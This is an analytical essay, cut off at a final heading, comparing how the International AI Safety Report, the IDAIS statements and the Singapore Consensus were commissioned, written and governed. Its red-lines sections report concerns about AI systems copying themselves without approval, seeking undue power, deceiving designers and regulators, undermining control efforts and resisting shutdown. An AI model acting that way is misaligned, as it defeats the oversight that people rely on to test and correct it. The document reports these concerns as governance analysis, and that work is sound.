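# The International AI Safety Report, IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus: mandate, accountability and legitimacy compared

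## The three documents and who asked for each

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence can cause harm, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, and how to prevent that harm. Experts in the field disagree about much of this, but since late 2023 three groups have tried to write down what they do agree on.

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a series of evidence reviews on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of mainly Chinese and Western scientists, which end in signed statements. The Singapore Consensus lists priorities for technical safety research and came out of two conferences that Singapore's government hosted.

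Who asked for each text matters because one that governments requested may get attention that a private statement does not. In return, its authors may have to give something up, such as the freedom to recommend a policy.

### Dates and places

The Report began with a speech on 26 October 2023, in which Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said he would propose an expert panel to publish a "State of AI Science report" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). A week later, on 1 and 2 November, governments, companies and researchers met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report* dates the interim version to 17 May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026,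 before a summit in India. Older documents call it the "State of the Science" report or, from February 2024, the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety.

IDAIS is slightly older than the summit. According to IDAIS, four scientists convened its first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Later meetings took place in Beijing (10–11 March 2024), Venice (5–8 September 2024) and Shanghai (22–25 July 2025). A newsletter on AI safety in China referred to the Shanghai statement as the "Shanghai Consensus" in its *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference, a name easy to confuse with the Singapore Consensus.

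A fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a notice in Chinese from the institute that Zhang founded. The meeting was about attacks that AI makes possible. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories called on states to treat the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat.

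The first Singapore conference met on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports its results. The second met on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) contains the revised list of priorities. It was published that July with a new companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight.

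Bengio and his three fellow founders of IDAIS were involved in all three documents. Yao, Russell and Zhang served as senior advisers to the 2026 Report, and all four sat on Singapore's steering committee that year. Because of this overlap, differences between the texts are more likely to come from the terms on which the leading scientists wrote than from their outlook.

### Mandate, accountability and legitimacy

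Here, a mandate means a request from a body with authority that specifies what question a piece of work should answer, who should write it and who should receive it. A minister who welcomes a conference's work has not given it a mandate, nor has a government that adds its name to a project already under way.

IDAIS belongs to a different tradition, the track-two dialogue, in which people from different countries meet without speaking for their governments, partly to inform those governments. The usual model is Pugwash, the Cold War conferences of scientists on nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to Pugwash, which it credits with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Noema is not independent of IDAIS, since its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped host the Venice meeting. The separation from government is also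 less clear in practice than in the definition. One signatory in Venice was Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singaporean agency that later ran the 2026 conference.

Accountability, which is easily confused with influence, is a duty to explain one's work to someone who can question it and impose a consequence. The IDAIS scientists presented their Beijing proposals to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to IDAIS. The officials could ask questions, but neither group was obliged to answer the other.

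A process is legitimate when people regard it as fair and entitled to be heard, whether or not its conclusions are accurate. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003), a paper from research on environmental policy, examines why some scientific advice changes decisions and some does not. It separates legitimacy from credibility, which is the adequacy of the evidence and arguments, and from salience, which is relevance to decision-makers' needs. It also finds that trying to strengthen one of these qualities usually weakens the others. A panel of prize-winning scientists may be credible and still look illegitimate to a country that had no say in choosing them. If governments could rewrite the scientists' text, that country might find the process fairer, but other scientists might trust the result less.

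With these terms in hand, one can put the same four questions to each document.

| | The Report | IDAIS | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | The UK government; the other governments at Bletchley agreed to support it | No outside body; four scientists convened the first meeting | Singapore's government, as host |
| With what authority? | That of one state, plus a summit agreement | The scientists' own reputations | That of one state |
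| Who set the question? | The UK, in a statement of November 2023; within it, the Report's chair | The conveners and participants | The host, with a committee of experts |
| Must any recipient respond? | No | No | No |

The last row is the same for all three documents, though talk of mandates and consensus can obscure this. The first cell is the one people dispute.

### What the countries at Bletchley agreed to

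Bengio's foreword to the 2026 Report traces it to a "mandate by world leaders" at Bletchley, and the Report's executive summary says the governments at the summit "initiated" it. On Bengio's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses stronger wording, saying that the series "was mandated by the nations attending". An earlier post, Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, describes an "international mandate" that followed a "resolution taken by 30 countries". The UK government's web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), says both that the Report "delivers on that mandate" of 30 nations and that the UK "commissioned Yoshua Bengio".

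The countries at the November 2023 summit jointly adopted one text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), on the first day. It does not mention a report. The countries put "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks on their agenda and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" (frontier AI being the most capable models of the day). If Bengio's "resolution" refers to anything in the Declaration, it must be this commitment to support a network, but a research network is different from a literature review with a named chair.

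The Report first appears on the second day of the summit, in *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement the UK government issued as chair. According to it, the countries represented "have agreed to support the development of" an international, independent and inclusive report. The attached list names 29 countries and the European Union, which later accounts call "30 nations". Mexico is on this list but not on the Declaration's. The statement names only the UK, as host, as the country that "has commissioned" Bengio. Under the statement's terms, the Report would review existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, make no policy recommendations, and be published before the next summit. The UK would supply the secretariat, and the other countries would send representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel, which would comment on drafts.

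Other British accounts from around the same time differ in how much agreement they attribute to other countries. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that all the countries "welcomed the UK's initiative" and that digital ministers were pleased "to commit to working together" on the Report. Paul Scully (2023), a junior technology minister, also used the word "welcomed" when he told Parliament about the summit a week later. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) went further, saying that he had proposed the panel, that "the whole international community has agreed", and that every country had committed to nominate experts. A UK government press release says the countries also agreed that Bengio would lead the work, whereas the chair's statement attributes that choice to the UK.

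Apart from the Declaration, then, the evidence for what other countries agreed to comes from the UK government, which had an interest in presenting the summit as a success. Even taken at face value, that evidence doesn't show a mandate from 30 governments. The UK proposed the Report before the summit opened, picked its author and defined its task. The other countries agreed to support it and to nominate people. The Report is therefore best described as a British commission with international backing. "Initiated" is wrong because the proposal came before the summit, and "mandated by the nations attending" is wrong because the other countries endorsed a report that the UK had commissioned.

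In a looser sense of the word, almost any agreed summit project has a mandate, since hosts usually draft the proposals and other delegations usually assent. The countries' assent at Bletchley also helped bring experts from China and the United States onto the first panel, which no private group could have arranged simply by announcing itself. But the mandate was much weaker than that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Sunak chose as his model. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created that panel in 1988, and it has member governments and a standing institution behind it. At Bletchley the countries promised to help produce a document, but in the published texts they did not promise to do anything once they had it.

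The agreement in the chair's statement also covered only one report, due before the next summit. The procedures of February 2024, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), apply to two versions of that report and leave the secretariat to "explore options" for anything after 2024. In January 2025 the UK government said it had agreed with participating countries to keep running the secretariat until the Report had a long-term international home, with Bengio as chair for 2025. The 2026 edition therefore rests on an extension of the Bletchley agreement and on a somewhat different set of countries. Twenty-nine states nominated members to its panel, and the United States was not among them.

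Nominating a panel member is a modest act, and other writers have tended to overstate its significance. In the first Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues called the Report "backed by 33 governments", but the 33 are 30 countries plus the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. According to its disclaimer, the Report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

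### Singapore as the hard case

The Singapore Consensus had the backing of Singapore's government from the start, but no group of states asked for it, so it doesn't fit a simple division between a mandated Report and a self-convened IDAIS. Two of the five writing coordinators in 2025 came from IMDA, a Singaporean government agency. In 2026 the agency supplied four of the seven members of the secretariat, and one of its officials sat on the steering committee. The other three secretariat members came from two non-profits, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes took part, as did an official from India's electronics ministry, but all the contributors wrote in their individual capacities.

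The stated purpose has shifted a little between editions. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the goal of the first meeting as "identifying and prioritising" the areas of technical research that experts broadly agree are valuable. The organisers also wanted a basis for conversation among policymakers, scientists and the public, and they called the result a "living document". By 2026 the emphasis had moved to funding. Bengio and colleagues write that Singapore organised the second conference "to drive investment by private and public actors in AI safety research". They describe their text as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document". They also call it an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report, from which they took many of the research proposals and much of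 the structure. Singapore's list may therefore gain some of the standing that governments gave the Report at Bletchley, though those governments never discussed the list.

Singapore has its own reasons to host. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Josephine Teo (2026) told participants that her country could not outspend its rivals on AI and would compete on trust instead. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" and added that small countries acting together could influence international norms. These motives do not discredit the research list, and the UK was no less self-interested. Scully told Parliament that the Bletchley summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety".

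The hosts' motives distinguish the Report from the Consensus less than one might expect, since in each case a single government chose a question and found scientists to answer it. The UK then got the other delegations to agree to support the work and had them nominate a panel, while Singapore invited individuals. The Consensus is therefore a national initiative with international authors. It began more like the Report than like IDAIS, but it is closer to IDAIS in whom it can claim to represent.

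The Singapore Consensus also lacks a definite recipient. The Report had to be ready for a summit, but the Consensus is addressed to research funders, companies and policymakers in general, and expresses the hope that some of them will use it. The nearest thing to a response is in Teo's speech, where she said Singapore was encouraged by offers of funding for the research projects on the list.

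## Evidence, research priorities or policy demands

An expert text on AI safety can report evidence, propose research, or tell governments and companies what to do. The three documents' treatment of AI-enabled cyberattacks illustrates the difference. The 2026 Report (Bengio and colleagues) gives evidence, noting that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets a research priority by calling for harder tests of AI's offensive abilities. The statement from the IDAIS meeting in London that April, which Tsinghua AIR reproduces in full, makes a policy demand that governments and developers set levels of cyber capability that would delay a model's release.

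Agreement among scientists settles less about research priorities than about evidence, and still less about policy demands. A sceptic can check the 77% figure against the competition's results. But whether to pay for harder tests also depends on what else the money could buy, and whether to delay a release depends on who would lose out from the delay.

### What each text may contain

The Report has the strictest rule on policy recommendations. Principle 11 of the procedures that the UK government published in February 2024 requires reports to be "neutral on policy issues" and rules out policy recommendations. Under principle 8, reports should state clearly where experts agree, explain why they disagree on other points, and present the debate objectively. The government planned to review these principles before any later report. The 2026 edition keeps the rule but words it slightly more loosely,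 stating that it "does not make specific policy recommendations". The word "specific" could leave room for general advice, but in its discussion of risk management practices the 2026 edition calls its approach "descriptive" and places recommendations outside its scope.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers only technical safety research and excludes research on AI policy, and the 2026 text has the same exclusion. This restricts the subject, whereas principle 11 restricts the kind of claim. The Consensus therefore can't propose a study of how licensing laws work, but it can call for government funding of technical research. That is its purpose, and a list of research priorities is already a recommendation about how to spend money.

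IDAIS has no comparable rule, and its signatories have made demands from the start. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists at the first meeting in 2023 called for coordinated global action on both research and governance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Beijing meeting in March 2024, calls on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The Report could only include such a figure as someone else's proposal.

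### Thresholds and red lines

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which someone is supposed to act. A red line is a capability or behaviour that its proposers say no AI system should be allowed to have or show. Thresholds and red lines are a good test of how the rules work in practice because all three bodies of text deal with both.

The Report says that twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, a document on how they plan to manage the risks of their most capable models. Many of the promises in these frameworks are "if-then" commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, the developer will tighten its security and control who can use the model.

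The companies' frameworks vary considerably. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development at its "Critical" level until safeguards met a set standard. Meta's framework ruled out release at "High" and called for development to stop at "Critical". Nvidia required models at its top level to have a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee. xAI based its thresholds on public benchmark scores.

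The International AI Safety Report also notes weaknesses in this system. There is little evidence on how well risk management practices work, and no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Third-party auditing is an obvious remedy, but the report attributes the argument for it to other researchers. It contains many such attributions because it is not allowed to make recommendations.

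The International AI Safety Report gives red lines a single entry in a table of mitigation methods. The entry defines the term, notes that it appears in public statements and in law, and adds that the literature has found problems with consensus and enforceability. The first source cited is the IDAIS statement from Beijing, which proposed red lines. Bengio, who chairs the Report, signed that statement.

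The Singapore documents treat red lines as something still to be worked out. In 2025, Song and colleagues listed "developing technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" as future work on testing. A year later, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues asked for "clear, operationalizable red lines" on AI systems' ability and tendency to undermine human control. "Operationalizable" here means, roughly, precise enough to test whether a system has crossed one. The request appears in a summary for policymakers, which cites the main text's section on assessing loss of control. That section covers how to measure warning signs such as resistance to shutdown but doesn't mention red lines, so the summary goes a little further than the research it summarises.

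The same paper notes that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after a model crossed a threshold. It describes carefully defined thresholds as an area where companies and governments may gain by cooperating, even with competitors, but does not say that governments should set them.

### What the IDAIS signatories demanded

In Beijing the scientists drew the lines themselves. According to the IDAIS statement, no AI system should:

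- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

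The red line on power prohibits an action, while those on cyberattacks and deception prohibit an ability. Testers can look for an ability before release, but banning it also rules out systems that would never use it. There is also no agreed way to measure "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". The signatories knew this and asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of systems crossing them. Singapore's 2026 request for workable red lines is very similar but doesn't include the prohibition.

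The IDAIS-Beijing statement proposed far-reaching enforcement. Governments would immediately start registering models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its regulations met global standards. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

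IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, called for developers to prove to their national authorities that no system they built or released would breach red lines like those in the Beijing statement. It proposed early-warning thresholds, which a model would reach before or as it approached a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds, but the developer of a model above them would submit a safety case, defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and states could require outside experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

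The Venice signatories said they were building on companies' voluntary policies, of the kind the Report describes. The company policies and the Venice proposal both set thresholds and attach duties to them, and they differ mainly in who judges the result. Most company frameworks let the developer decide whether its model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, whereas the Venice proposal would require the developer to persuade a public authority.

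This standard is demanding because the signatories wrote that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not yet exist. If a state took the standard literally and made approval compulsory, it might have to block every model above the thresholds until that science existed. The statement does not settle whether its signatories would accept that result.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception. According to IDAIS, the signatories pointed to growing evidence that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and tended to do so. They repeated the demand that governments require safety assurance from developers. They also called for systems that are safe by design and for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Verification had been mainly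 a research topic in Venice, but in Shanghai it became a condition on the red lines themselves. This change suits the subject, because if a system can deceive the people who test it, a developer's own test results are weaker evidence that it will stay within the lines.

The London statement of April 2026 proposes thresholds but no red lines. The thresholds would trigger testing and delayed release under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", though the delays need not be permanent. The signatories judged that frontier systems could already perform attacks that once took specialists weeks, and they expected people and groups with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They also asked governments to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

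Scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing said that no AI system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously. Two years later, scientists from the same series of meetings proposed conditions for releasing models with advanced cyberattack capabilities. They may still want the prohibition, but the technology had advanced so quickly that the conditions of release had become more pressing.

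### Does neutrality keep governments together?

The British procedures don't explain principle 11, but the reason is probably that a text without recommendations can keep all the governments involved. They disagree about AI policy but can still share facts.

Governments plainly disagree, but not about everything. Bengio and colleagues note that the level of risk people find acceptable may vary between regions because political and cultural contexts differ. They also report that China, the European Union and the United States have all called for, and begun to implement, measures to produce more evidence about AI risks. Across these and other jurisdictions, the measures include safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A rule against all recommendations therefore also excludes advice that several major governments have partly accepted. The IDAIS statements show that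 Chinese and Western scientists can agree on ambitious policies, but they are only weak evidence of agreement between governments, because the scientists were not committing their governments to anything.

Sharing facts is easiest where the evidence is good. The Report describes the evidence as robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the Report relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Two governments could accept all of this work and still disagree about how much proof they need before acting. The Report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave societies exposed. The Report does not say which danger is worse, because that would amount to policy advice.

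Better evidence would not remove the difficulty entirely. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists from China, the US and elsewhere can jointly work out which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before deployment. But Dong also calls it naive to think that verification can take politics out of technology altogether, and mentions the placement of red lines in that context. Principle 8 offers a partial solution. If the Report records disagreements fairly, governments need only accept its description of the dispute and do not have to share every conclusion.

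The conclusion that a text without recommendations can keep every government involved is too strong, since the United States nominated nobody to the 2026 panel even though the rule against recommendations remained in place. Neutrality may still help, and the ministerial forewords to the 2026 edition give some evidence of this. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, connects the Report with trust, AI adoption and economic growth. His Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, links AI safety to inclusion and calls fair access to data and computing power essential. Each could present the same findings in terms of his own government's policy, which would have been harder if the Report had included the demands in the Venice statement.

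Readers can also take a finding as a recommendation when none was intended. TIME magazine and the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, both reported that the Report "recommends" layered safeguards. The Report says that several layers of protection can make AI systems more robust, because one layer may hold when another fails, and compares this to how vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infections. This is strictly a claim about what works, but it is natural to read it as advice because almost nobody wants AI systems to be less robust.

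The rule also has a drawback for the policymakers it is meant to serve. The table that contains red lines is in alphabetical order, starting with acceptable use policies. A minister deciding whether to legislate for red lines or let companies write their own rules will find both options there, unranked. The case for neutrality is persuasive where governments are deeply divided, as they would probably be over Beijing's proposal on market access, but weaker where the evidence favours one measure and few governments object to it.

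### What the 2026 Report left out

The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, but producing it still requires deciding what to cover. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, among other subjects. The 2026 edition drops these four, as acknowledged in a footnote, to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities.

Bengio writes in his foreword that the change followed extensive consultation. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report complements other work, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Report adds in its introduction that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited.

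These are reasonable grounds, but they rest on a judgment about what policymakers most need, which evidence alone can't decide. The Report also cites the Bletchley Declaration for its emphasis on frontier risks, while noting that the Declaration recognised fairness, human rights and privacy too. The Declaration could therefore have supported either a narrow or a broad scope. The word "emerging" doesn't clearly separate what is included from what is left out, since the Report still covers the effects of AI on jobs and human autonomy.

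The narrower scope is also hard to reconcile with principle 4 of the UK government's 2024 procedures, under which reports should aim to be comprehensive about the risks of the AI systems they cover. The Report still covers general-purpose AI, which still raises questions of bias and copyright. Although the Report makes no recommendations, it is now less useful to a government worried mainly about discrimination than to one worried about biological weapons.

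### How Singapore moved between editions

The two Singapore texts have the same exclusion of policy research, but the second comes much closer to giving policy advice.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development and control | The same three, plus societal resilience, previously a topic under control |
| Role of thresholds | "useful markers for further intervention" | "early warnings or red lines" |
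| Research on AI policy | Excluded | Excluded |
| Summary by policy area | None | Seven areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control |
| AI agents | Part of the research agenda | Part of the agenda, with a separate report on managing their risks |

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say they made resilience a separate area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The summary by policy area begins by stating that the Consensus is not a policy document. Its purpose, they write, is to put the research in terms that can inform funding, standards and international coordination.

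Most of the entries in the Singapore Consensus are research topics, such as studies of how much an AI model helps a would-be attacker. Others are closer to actions for governments or companies, such as sharing reports of serious cyber incidents and screening commercial DNA orders. The IDAIS signatories in London had asked for mandatory screening a month before the Singapore conference. The Singapore Consensus lists screening as a priority but does not say who should require it.

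On child sexual abuse material, they write that the science is comparatively mature and that the main obstacles include standardisation and adoption. In the executive summary, they write more broadly that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers. In 2025, Song and colleagues had said only that technical solutions were necessary but not sufficient.

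The 2026 Singapore Consensus does not propose any particular law or regulator, so its claim not to be a policy document is defensible. Still, its call for stronger incentives is a policy conclusion, if a vague one. That conclusion was hard to avoid, because if developers had the means to prevent many of the incidents and didn't use them, more research will not solve the whole problem. A list of research priorities that omitted this would mislead its readers.

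The companion report on AI agents goes further, setting out ten principles for how organisations should behave. Three apply to design: least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability. Validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability apply to testing and deployment, while runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight apply to agents in operation. For each principle, the report describes the governance context in places such as the US, China, Singapore and the EU, and practices that companies already use. It is addressed to developers, the organisations that deploy agents and cloud providers, among others. The report acknowledges that the evidence is uneven; it is less settled for systems in which many agents interact.

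## Who controls the text and to whom the authors answer

How firmly a rule about a document's content holds depends on who applies it. Yoshua Bengio applies the rules for the Report. The people who sign an IDAIS statement are responsible for it, while a committee of experts and a government agency jointly manage the draft of the Singapore Consensus.

| | The Report | IDAIS | Singapore Consensus |
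|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors? | The chair, whom the UK chose | The conveners and organisers | The host and its expert committee |
| Who pays? | The UK government, at least for the secretariat | Donors other than corporate AI labs | Singapore's government, as host |
| Who runs the secretariat? | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the institute Bengio founded | The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit | A government agency and two non-profits |
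| Who has the last word? | The chair | Each signatory, on whether to sign | The committee and the writing coordinators |
| How does dissent appear? | In a footnote or appendix, if a panel member asks | As a missing signature | As an omission from the list |
| Who could end the work? | The UK government or the chair | The conveners, organisers or donors | Singapore's government |

### The Report's chair and panel

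Under the UK government's 2024 procedures, the chair makes the final decisions on the Report's scope, writing group and content, including the wording. The chair also appoints the senior advisers. The secretariat recruits the writers, collects the Expert Advisory Panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience, so British officials can suggest changes but can't require them. In January 2025, eight of the ten secretariat members worked at the British institute and two at Mila. A year later, nine worked at the British institute and five at Mila.

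In the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. The UK Government later went further, saying there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. That can't be literally true, because according to the same web page the writers considered feedback from industry and included it where needed. Bengio had kept company representatives out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies had some influence over the later editions, but no control. Fourteen reviewed the January 2025 edition and eighteen the 2026 edition, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

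The panel has little formal power. Under the 2024 procedures, it meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts, but the chair decides if its members cannot agree. Members then see a near-final version and may have their "differing views" noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, is the only member known to have used this right. An appendix to the interim version contains two entries from him and no dissents from the other 31 nominees. He objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and could leave the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for future versions to cover AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, along with regulations that might reduce the harm. He called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant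 omission.

Neither of the two full editions lists such an appendix in its contents. This doesn't prove that everyone agreed, because members could have used footnotes and most objections probably end at the drafting stage. The contributors write in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Readers can therefore learn that the experts disagree, but seldom which experts do. It is also unclear whether the right to record dissent still exists, because the 2024 procedures covered only the first two versions. Bengio and colleagues don't mention this right when they describe the 2026 process, saying only that the writers incorporated feedback "where appropriate".

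### What government backing means

Each government that backs the International AI Safety Report has nominated someone to its panel to comment on the Report, but has not approved the text. The panel "provided technical feedback only", according to the 2026 Report. In February 2026 a press release from the office of the Report's chair described the Report as "backed by" this panel. The second Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, changes this to "backed by 29 national governments".

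The Report's disclaimer was firmer in its first two versions, which lacked the word "necessarily". Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text, but neither he nor any government vouches for every sentence in it.

The number of backers depends on whether one counts international organisations.

| Version | Countries | International organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
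| January 2025 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |
| February 2026 | 29 | EU, UN, OECD | 32 |

Song and colleagues' figure of 33 includes both countries and international organisations, while the later figure of 29, which Bengio and colleagues also give, is for countries alone. Only the United States had dropped out. The membership list in the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 still includes a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, and an update to the Report that the UK government released that October still gives the number of countries as 30. The 2026 edition's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is correct for the total of 32, but is easy to misread as meaning over 30 countries.

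Governments have much more power over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), Sunak's model for the Report, than over the Report itself. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help define the questions the IPCC examines, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. They approve these summaries line by line, while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. A government that has accepted each line will find it awkward to reject the findings later, but the scientists must negotiate their summary with governments that may dislike it. The IPCC's assessment cycles take six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The interim version of the AI report took about six months. AI changes so quickly that a summary approved line by line could describe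 systems no longer in use by the time governments agree on it.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, April 2025) suggested an option between these two, in which a council of 40 member states would oversee an expert committee. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, though any one state could add a dissenting footnote. The proposal argued that some political influence would make states more likely to find the work relevant. A single government could not block a finding under this plan, but a large majority could rewrite one, which no group of governments can do to the Report.

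### Signatures and drafting rounds

IDAIS has no panel and no chair with the final say. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the meetings with local partners. In 2024 the forum was a "fiscally sponsored project" of the research non-profit FAR.AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In such an arrangement, an established charity usually receives and administers the project's money. The forum says it takes no funding from corporate AI labs, but that statement doesn't identify its donors.

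IDAIS publishes the names of the signatories from each meeting, but no criteria for inviting them and no rule for settling disputes over wording. People who object can decline to sign, but outsiders can't tell whether someone who didn't sign disagreed, was absent or had an employer who wouldn't allow it.

A signature also doesn't show that someone helped write the statement. In Venice, the scientists spent the first half of the event working on their text, then presented it to policy experts who had joined them. One of those experts, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, signed the statement. Heide, McGurk and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, who organised or sponsored the event, also signed it.

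The Singapore Consensus process looks more like peer review. A planning committee of eight experts prepared a consultation draft in 2025 and sent it to all conference participants. The draft went through several rounds of revision based on written and in-person comments, and the final text was meant to capture "points of broad consensus". It sets no threshold for such a consensus and has no section for minority views, so a proposal with too little support would be left out with no record of it. Because the contributors wrote as individuals, their agreement did not commit their organisations.

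The 2026 edition went through a similar process under a steering committee of 14. Beyond the government staff already described, three organisations had notable roles:

- Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, had one steering committee member, one of the three lead writers, another writing coordinator and two people in the secretariat.
- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had one person in each of the three groups.
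- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, had a seat on the steering committee.

Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei were among the other contributors. This let the companies influence research priorities that might later become standards for them. It also brought in people who know how frontier systems work. The document does not appear lenient toward their employers, since it says developers need stronger incentives to adopt existing safety methods.

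### Does nomination make a text answerable to the public?

The case for government nomination is that the public can hold governments to account, governments can hold their nominees to account, and the nominees can hold the authors to account.

Governments answer to the public in only some countries. Irish voters can remove their government, but Saudi and Chinese citizens, whose governments both have nominees on the panel, have no comparable power. Even in a democracy, few people are likely to base their vote on whom the government chose to advise a scientific report.

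Governments have some control over their nominees. Many nominees are serving officials, and the United States changed its nominee between January and July 2025. Others are not officials. Japan, for example, chose a Sony executive. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025) reports that Seoighe saw himself as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, which is a sensible way to gather technical comments but not the job of a political representative.

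The argument fails because the nominees on the panel have little power over the authors. Bengio must hear the panel's comments, but he may reject them, and the panel can't remove him or withhold the text. The UK also states in its notice that members will "share and promote the findings" at home, so they serve as advocates for the Report as much as checks on it.

The UK is a partial exception. It supplies most of the secretariat and could withdraw it, and ministers must answer to Parliament for that spending. This gives the British public, unlike people in Kenya or Brazil, an indirect say in whether the Report continues, but not in what it contains.

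### Does self-convening make a text independent?

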